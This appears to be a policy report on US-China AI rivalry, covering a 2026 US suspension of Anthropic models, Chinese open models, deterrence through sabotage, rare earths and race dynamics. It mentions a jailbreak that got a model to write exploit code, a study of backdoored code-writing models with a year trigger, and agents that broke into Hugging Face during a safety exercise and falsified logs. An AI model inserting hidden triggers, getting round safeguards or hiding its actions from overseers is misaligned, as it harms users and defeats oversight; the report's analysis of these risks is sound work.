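Companies that sell access to closed models have power over their users, and so do the governments that regulate these companies, as the United States showed in June 2026. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights gives up most of this power. The fourth premise, that wide use gives lasting power, is therefore weakest for the free models that made Chinese labs popular with foreign developers.

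### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on public sale with strong safeguards against hacking. A few partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to help them defend their software. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

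The order required a licence for any foreigner to have access. 赵, in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, cites a Bloomberg report that the order relied on an export rule about technology that foreign military intelligence might use. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, writes that Amazon's report raised concern in the White House about Chinese access. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result,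 but if it is right, this technique gave China nothing that a Chinese lab hadn't already built.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days, with a stricter filter that also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

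*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or contractual remedy. Few of these countries could build a replacement. The paper puts the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier models at about 90 percent, and the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles each year. Gul says in *The AI rationale is shifting, to cost and trust*, published in the Hindustan Times, that Europeans have realised they are "at best renters" of American technology.

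The suspension proved that Washington can cut off a closed American model within hours, but it is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cutoff would do. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and its customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Losing Opus 4.8 as well would have been far more disruptive. The government also demanded nothing from the countries it cut off, so nobody learned what they would have conceded to get the model back.

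### Who turned to GLM-5.2

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at 5:21 p.m. Beijing time on 13 June, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. That was exactly 12 hours after Anthropic received the order. Z.ai released the model first to subscribers of its coding service, on a Saturday, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* described as an unusual day for a release. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie complained that blockades like the American one left AI systems "subject to revocation at any moment".

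Software developers responded quickly. The Stack reports that within about two weeks a member of the technical staff at Databricks, an American cloud company, described demand for GLM-5.2 as "astonishing". Chen and Soni report that the model overtook Anthropic's on OpenRouter, and that start-ups and smaller companies were moving much faster than large ones. An analyst told them that some European companies were discussing whether to use it. Ramp, an American invoicing company, recorded a sharp rise in June in the number of American firms paying for DeepSeek, so Z.ai was not the only Chinese lab to gain. None of these accounts names a large company that replaced Claude because of the suspension.

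Price probably mattered more than fear of another order. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5* reports that GLM-5.2 cost $2.40 per task and Fable 5 cost $31 in Artificial Analysis's test of long office tasks. At the end of July, a month after Fable 5 had returned, GLM-5.2 was still processing more than twice as many tokens on OpenRouter as Opus 4.8. If customers had come only because of the suspension, many would probably have left by then. The suspension did help advertise Z.ai and gave cautious companies a reason to keep a second supplier.

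### What a downloaded copy changes

Nobody else can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 that a company runs on its own machines. But the model is so large (744 billion parameters) that most customers use it through Z.ai or another host. Z.ai could cut off its own customers, as Anthropic did, but they could move to another host with the same weights, probably within days. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, so customers of that model have no other host to go to. Alibaba therefore has the same kind of power over them as Anthropic has over Claude users.

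Washington has some power over Chinese open models too. American cloud companies host many of them, mostly on Nvidia chips, and the government could order these companies to stop. In June, two congressional committees were already investigating American firms for using Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to smaller countries as a hedge, but warn that it is more politically exposed than people assume. A Malaysian company that runs GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips may depend more on Washington than on Beijing.

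A supplier can also withhold new versions. Old copies keep working but fall behind. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a model that nobody updates falls another 21 points behind the frontier in 18 months, about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A single lab gains little by withholding new versions, because its customers can take the next model from a competitor. Beijing could do more by refusing export licences to all Chinese labs at once, but users would switch to open models from other countries and lose only the difference in quality. They would also have months to prepare, so the threat would be weak in a crisis.

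Luong expects that if developers everywhere start from Chinese models, China will shape the architecture, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders. This could happen, but it would give China little to bargain with. Huawei earns fees from 5G because it owns patents that other manufacturers need, whereas GLM-5.2's licence lets anyone use and change the model for free. For paid services, the most important format is American. DeepSeek designed its service to accept requests written for OpenAI's, so a customer could switch to DeepSeek, or back again, by changing a few lines of code.

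Chinese models might also create demand for Chinese chips. Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips and no Nvidia ones, but outsiders haven't confirmed this. Even if it is true, the trained models can run on other chips, and the American companies that host GLM-5.2 use the chips they already have. Huawei also can't yet meet demand in China, so it has few chips to sell to foreign buyers who would prefer them. Wider use of Chinese models could do more to raise demand for Huawei's chips if labs started to release models that ran well only on Ascend.

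A developer's influence over what a model says remains after others download it. In American government tests in 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The effect can extend to code. Also in 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of political training rather than deliberate sabotage.

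Deliberate sabotage is possible, however. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such a hidden trigger in a popular open model could do a lot of damage, though nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese lab has planted one. A lab has to build in a trigger, or any political slant, before release, and can't change it in copies that others hold. Beijing could use this influence for propaganda or covert attacks, but it can't offer to withdraw it in return for a concession without admitting that it exists.

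### The two loops

Wide use could also strengthen a supplier by helping it build its next model. Luong describes two feedback loops that she thinks benefit China. In software, a lab publishes a model, others adapt it, and the lab learns from their work to build a better model, which attracts more users. In physical industry, factories, warehouses and robots that use AI produce data that isn't on the web. Developers train on this data, and the improved models spread to more factories.

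Good evidence supports the first half of the software loop. In late 2025, developers were uploading nearly twice as many adaptations of Chinese models to Hugging Face as of American models. Chinese labs also improve each other's models. DeepSeek claimed, for example, that the Qwen model it trained on R1's answers could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

The second half is harder to demonstrate. Luong doesn't show that the 100,000 adaptations of Qwen made the next Qwen better. Many are compressed copies that Alibaba can't learn anything from, and American labs can study the useful ones too. Alibaba also gets no usage data from copies that run on other companies' machines, so it may learn nothing from Airbnb's use of Qwen in its customer service chatbot. Companies that run closed services receive what their users type, although American developers generally promise not to train on business customers'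 data without permission.

As an example of the industrial loop, Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that inspects products with high-definition cameras and AI. The system cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saves over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This shows that AI can pay for itself in a factory on a small scale, but not that the factory's data improved a model anyone else uses. Robotics offers better evidence. AgiBot and Fourier, two Chinese robot makers, have published training data for robots, and a Shanghai laboratory built a robot control model from a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters.

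Small models are central to Luong's argument. She cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models can handle most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of a frontier model. A factory can adapt and run a small model without the chips the United States restricts, so export controls hardly affect this loop. This is a strong point, but many of the best small models are distilled from large ones, which still take a lot of compute to train.

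Sharing the data is a bigger obstacle. Luong acknowledges that China's data security law limits the exchange of personal data between companies. Tang Jie wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck. Manufacturers also have little reason to give their production data to a developer that sells to their competitors. Since 2023, Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which encourages them to collect it but may also make them less willing to give it away.

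If the industrial loop works, it will mainly make Chinese industry more productive. It would give China power over foreigners only through the products they buy, such as robots that need software updates and spare parts from their manufacturer. These customers would be in much the same position as Huawei's.

### AI Plus and its results so far

The AI Plus programme is meant to speed up this kind of use at home. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025 with targets of more than 70 percent "penetration" for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It did not define penetration precisely, so officials may be able to report success regardless of what happens in factories. In January 2026, the industry ministry and other agencies published a plan for manufacturing that calls for three to five general models in deep use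 in the sector, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027. These targets are easier to count, but they measure what companies build rather than what they gain from it.

China has an enormous number of machines for AI to control. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use no language model, so the figures show how quickly Chinese manufacturers invest in automation and how much room they have to use AI, but not how much AI they already use.

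Direct measures of AI use in China differ. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States. A Chinese government agency, which relies on surveys, had counted 515 million users of generative AI in June of that year, or 36.5 percent of the population. Microsoft's estimate for China is probably too low because it relies on data from the company's own products, which fewer people use there. Neither figure distinguishes people who use AI for work from those who only chat with it.

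Subsidies have also produced unused capacity. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Luong notes that data centres there were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed case that use matters more than invention. He argues that the advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the country that spreads it most widely, even if another country invented it or makes the best version. Such technologies change a whole economy, but only after thousands of companies have reorganised their work around them. Electric motors, for example, provided only about half of the power in American factories some 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Ding therefore rejects the common belief that a country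 rises by dominating a few new industries.

Ding's main example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemicals and had outstanding scientists, but he argues that the United States overtook the other industrial powers in productivity because its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could install and adapt the machines. Ding calls such training and shared technical standards "skill infrastructure" and thinks it matters more than a small elite of inventors.

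Ding doubts that China can carry out AI Plus, although this argument seems to favor it. In a 2023 article, he sorted the indicators in an international innovation index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China ranked about 14th on average for innovation and about 47th for diffusion. He concludes that people who judge China by its research and its leading companies overestimate its power. Chinese businesses have also been slow to adopt cloud computing, which is consistent with the low diffusion ranking.

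China adopted mobile payments, electric cars and industrial robots faster than the United States did, which critics can cite against Ding, although these technologies are more specific than AI. Ding's index data are also now several years old. AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a company can add a model to software it already uses. But the company still has to change how its staff work before it gains much, so Ding is probably right that the largest effects will take years.

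His theory creates another difficulty for the fourth premise. If a country benefits mainly from using AI throughout its economy, a free Chinese model helps any country whose companies adopt it. An American start-up that builds on Qwen adds to American productivity, and Alibaba may earn nothing from it. Open release could even help the United States more than China if American companies are better at using the models.

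### If AI takes over AI research

Ding's theory assumes that leaders and followers will both have decades to adopt AI. People who think frontier capability decides the competition reject this assumption because they expect recursive self-improvement to turn a small lead into a large one.

Suppose American models improve by 14 ECI points a year and Chinese models follow six months behind, a gap of 7 points. The leading American model then becomes good enough to make research four times as fast. In the six months before a Chinese model reaches the same level, the American lab gains 28 points, which would have taken two years at the old speed. If the Chinese lab also works four times as fast from then on, it stays six months behind, but the gap is now 28 points instead of 7. If it has fewer chips and manages only twice the old speed, it needs a year to gain 28 points, so its lag also grows from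 six months to a year.

Wide use of older models would give China little power in this case. Customers would pay for a model that could design a drug or secure a network if their free one couldn't, and the leading country could decide who got access to it. The leading lab might also keep its best model for its own research, where Chinese labs couldn't distil it. The June suspension makes this part of the argument more believable, because it showed that the US government was prepared to restrict the strongest models when it saw a security risk.

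The argument depends on the loop sustaining itself. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so research effort has to grow just to keep progress steady. The usual test is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates even without more chips when this number is above one, but slows down again when it is below one. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a midpoint of 1.2, so the outcome is very uncertain. A shortage of chips could also slow the loop, since AI researchers would still need chips to run experiments.

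In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

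These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The likely effect on research speed is also smaller than it sounds. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no human time, and staff time were the only limit on research, staff could spend all their time on the other 74 percent, and research would move about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real gain is probably smaller, because people still supervise Claude and experiments still wait for chips. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

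An independent test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. This suggests that the agents lacked judgement about what to investigate and which results to trust, rather than the ability to write code. The test covered only two cases, and stronger models have come out since.

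A self-sustaining loop should also speed up progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's data show a steady pace over the two years to September 2026. But those data may not yet include models trained with much more AI help, and the strongest ones may remain unreleased, so the steady trend doesn't rule out an acceleration in 2027. An acceleration would weaken the argument for Chinese dominance through wide use much more than losing a few customers would.

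## Whether the rivalry can stay short of confrontation

The fifth premise is that American countermeasures don't stop Chinese labs and that neither side resorts to force. The slow spread of Chinese models is unlikely to provoke force by itself, but a sudden lead at the frontier could. An American lab is more likely than a Chinese one to gain such a lead. Countermeasures short of force are the bigger obstacle for Chinese labs, although Washington has already dropped or delayed some of these measures because of China's hold over critical minerals.

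### What could turn competition into confrontation

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to act first, even if that expectation is wrong. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. If Chinese leaders agree, they would see an American breakthrough as a threat to China's security, not only a commercial defeat.

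Taiwan's factories make most of the chips on which both countries train their models. The American chip industry's trade association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2022 the island had 69 percent of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips, and they expected its share to fall to 47 percent by 2032 as factories open elsewhere. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade would cut off most of Nvidia's supply of new chips.

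A halt to chip production in Taiwan would hurt Chinese labs as well as American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that in April 2026, about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies came from foreign chips, most of which TSMC had made in Taiwan. American controls weaken this shared interest in keeping the factories running, because Chinese labs have less to lose from a halt when they can buy or rent fewer of these chips. Beijing might also gain more from a disruption that mainly slows the Americans as its own labs fall further behind. This is a real drawback of the controls, but its effect on Beijing's decision is probably small compared with everything else China would risk by attacking Taiwan, including war with the United States and the loss of much of its foreign trade.

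Advanced models could also start a crisis without anyone ordering an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two incidents from 2026. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether an American company had lost control of its software or the American government was attacking.

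Espionage against laboratories has so far led to trials and sanctions. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Spying accusations also didn't stop the two presidents from holding a summit in Beijing in May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) notes that 48 hours before Trump landed, prosecutors charged a Californian mayor with acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

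### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have the best-known theory of how a bid for AI supremacy would lead to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could overwhelm its rivals militarily.
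2. The rivals would see this coming and treat it as a threat to their survival.
3. They could stop it, because AI projects are easy to damage. They might secretly corrupt a training run, then turn to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.
4. Since every state knows this, none makes the attempt.

This theory is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends the theory, adds that a rival could regard building superintelligence as an act of war because it might undermine nuclear deterrence.

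The theory's proponents think this kind of deterrence will emerge naturally but could fail through misunderstanding. They therefore want the two countries to communicate, watch each other's projects, develop methods of sabotage and build data centres away from cities.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that monitoring a rival's AI progress is harder than advocates of deterrence admit. Satellites can find large data centres, and customs records give some idea of chip supplies, but neither reveals what a lab has learned to do with its chips. GLM-5.3, for example, improved on GLM-5.2 mainly through better post-training, which a foreign government would have learned little about from these sources. A government relying on them could miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed one had happened.

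The damage might not last long either. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive, so destroying a data centre wouldn't destroy the model. The attacker would mainly be destroying chips. If a country's compute grows at a steady rate and deliveries continue, the delay is

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / share of compute left)

If a country's computing capacity doubles every eight months, losing a tenth of its chips would set it back by about five weeks, and losing half would set it back by eight months. Losing a lab's largest cluster at a critical moment could do more harm than these estimates imply. But a lasting delay would take repeated attacks, which would be hard to distinguish from war.

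It is also unclear when a state should act, because AI improves gradually and offers no single event, like a missile launch, to respond to. Even a red line at AI that does AI research without people would be hard to apply. AI is taking over this work by degrees, as Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest, and no particular percentage marks the point at which Beijing should intervene. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, identifies a key assumption in such schemes, which is that outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of progress in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

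Stronger defences could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

These objections make MAIM an unreliable way to keep the peace. A frightened government might still attempt sabotage, even with poor information and only a short delay to gain.

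### Whether market share would provoke an attack

None of this applies well to a gradual gain in users. If Chinese models spread over several years, no single moment would make an attack urgent. There would also be little to attack, because bombing a data centre in Inner Mongolia wouldn't remove GLM-5.2 from a server in Jakarta. Washington also has much less drastic options, such as banning Chinese models from government work, pressing American cloud companies to drop them, or paying for better open models of its own. When Huawei gained market share in telecommunications, the governments that objected used bans and subsidies.

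A gradual gain could still become dangerous if, for example, investigators found a deliberate trigger hidden in a Chinese model that American hospitals or power companies relied on. Washington might treat the trigger as sabotage already under way, even if the lab had planted it years earlier.

Confrontation is more likely if an American lab, rather than a Chinese one, begins to pull far ahead through AI that improves itself, because Beijing would then have reason to fear a decisive disadvantage. Neither government has that reason while Chinese labs stay a few months behind and compete on price.

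### Rare earths and American chip policy

China's strongest means of retaliation short of force is its control of critical minerals. These include the 17 metals called rare earths, several of which go into powerful magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. Chipmakers also use gallium and germanium, which are not rare earths and which China controls separately. The dates of the Chinese measures below come mainly from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

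| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Tightens controls on chips and chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Requires licences to export seven rare earths | Raises tariffs on most countries |
| June and July 2025 | Agrees to approve more rare-earth exports | Lets Nvidia sell the H20 again |
| October and November 2025 | Widens the rare-earth controls, then suspends the new ones and the December 2024 ban for a year | Delays a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year |
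| November 2026 | Threatens countermeasures, then extends the suspensions by two months | Restricts rented computing power |

China's rare-earth controls have clearly influenced American chip policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the reversal on the H20 was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the reversal. The affiliates rule, which would have extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, is better evidence. Washington delayed it as part of the November 2025 trade truce, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

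Washington got less in return than it claimed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described a commitment by China to "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had only suspended the measures aimed specifically at the United States. China's general licensing rules and its ban on sales for American military use remain.

These minerals are hard to replace quickly. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites estimates that China produced 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite in 2025. The United States is organising other suppliers through Pax Silica, a group with 26 signatories. However, The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* notes that the group's declaration isn't binding and that China is the largest refiner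 of 19 of 20 strategic minerals.

This power has limits. In November 2026, the American rule on rented computing power came out days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the presidents' understandings and threatened to respond, but it renewed the suspension on 24 November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that bringing back the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. China would lose its tariff relief and give other countries a stronger reason to open their own mines and refineries. Beijing can therefore make Washington hesitate over new restrictions, but it can't reliably prevent them. The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

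### The talks of 2026

AI became a separate subject in the trade negotiations. AI guardrails and chip sales were on the agenda at the Beijing summit in May, according to The Next Web. The summit also produced a Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that it covers only "non-sensitive goods" and excludes advanced chips, AI and Taiwan.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in the days before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. They had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the more recent talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

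After the September summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese account was more restrained. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. Beijing later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence".

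The two governments didn't explain which incidents they would report or what information they would share. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely case is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing those reports on. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A warning would be most useful in the first hours, while the victim is still working out who is responsible, but the sender would have to admit a dangerous failure to its main rival.

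There is no clear sign that the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments may have counted that as the exchange.

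The talks produced few concrete results. Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Neither government has said how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. A day after meeting Xi, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

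### Limits that each side could check

Some researchers want the two countries to go much further and limit AI development itself. In 2025 MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2023 that countries should enforce a moratorium by bombing illegal data centres if necessary. Such enforcement resembles MAIM, except that governments would agree on the limit in advance.

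Any such agreement needs a way to catch cheating. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed one in 2023. AI chips would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and developers would hand over records of their training runs. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of each run to confirm that the records matched the fingerprints. If a forbidden run used a certain share of a country's chips, the chance of finding at least one of them is

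chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share)^(chips inspected)

If the run used 1 percent of the chips, inspecting 300 would expose it about 95 percent of the time.

This works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. The gap between ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of smuggled chips in China is more than 500 times the computing power of the cluster that trained DeepSeek V3, so Washington could hardly be confident that it had found every site. American officials also remember that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

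Beijing has its own reasons to doubt inspections, which would reveal where its best data centres are and how they work. That information would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. Chinese officials already distrust monitoring features in American chips. They questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 chip after members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location.

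Even with perfect inspections, the two countries would disagree about where to set a limit on compute. Freezing it at present levels would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one, while an equal ceiling would let China catch up. China has the same objection to nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. Global Times calls such talks neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a similar problem in AI, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The incident channel is easier to agree on, because neither country has to count the other's chips or slow down its own labs to report an accident.

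## Why competition could lead developers to accept more risk

Without an agreement to limit AI development, each developer has to decide for itself how cautious to be. Race pressure is the incentive to give up caution for speed because a rival may get ahead. Simple mathematical models show how this pressure can lead sensible people to take risks that none of them would take without rivals. In these models, hostility makes a race more dangerous, but whether a close race is worse than one with a clear leader depends on the model.

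### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Safety work takes time or computing power that a developer could use to get ahead.
2. Whoever builds a very powerful AI system first gains far more than anyone who builds one later.
3. Each side would rather run some risk of disaster than let its rival succeed.

Each side therefore takes more risk than it would without a rival, even if neither is reckless. A developer that would gladly spend another six months on testing may skip the extra testing because it expects its competitor not to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind.

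The usual historical example is the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe how the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. Scientists found the danger very unlikely, but some still worried until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, yet the test went ahead two months after Germany surrendered, so a race can evidently continue after the rival has dropped out.

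Speed also limits how much safety researchers can learn from each generation of AI models. They learn a good deal by studying and using current systems. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if developers move twice as fast, researchers have each generation for only half as long. They would therefore learn less from it even if nobody cut the safety budget.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

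score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

A team's enmity, e, can be understood as the largest risk of disaster it would accept to avoid losing. If e is 0.6, the team values a rival's success at 0.4, the same as a project of its own with a 60 percent chance of disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

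A team with no rival would choose complete safety, since it would win anyway. Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level slightly below s − D. The follower compares two values:

letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)
overtaking: just under s − D

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader that chooses a higher safety level than D/e therefore gives the follower a reason to overtake it, and a leader that chooses a lower one takes extra risk for nothing. The leader settles on

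s = min(1, D/e)

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts a 50 percent risk of disaster. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and overtaking would mean going below a safety level of 0.2. Other values give very different results:

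| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The model is useful only for working out which changes raise the risk and which lower it. Its percentages are not forecasts, because the model measures a lead by how much safety the leader could add and still win, and nobody knows how to convert a six-month lag into that unit.

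### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
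| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting its safety level. If they know every team's capability, adding teams makes the runner-up likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

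More surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities can increase the danger. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to hurry. Public benchmarks and open model weights let competitors compare their capabilities, so in this example they would add to the danger.

### What the model implies for the United States and China

In the model, the risk rises when the lag is shorter or hostility is greater. Distillation, published research and free model weights all help Chinese labs stay close, so they put pressure on the American leader.

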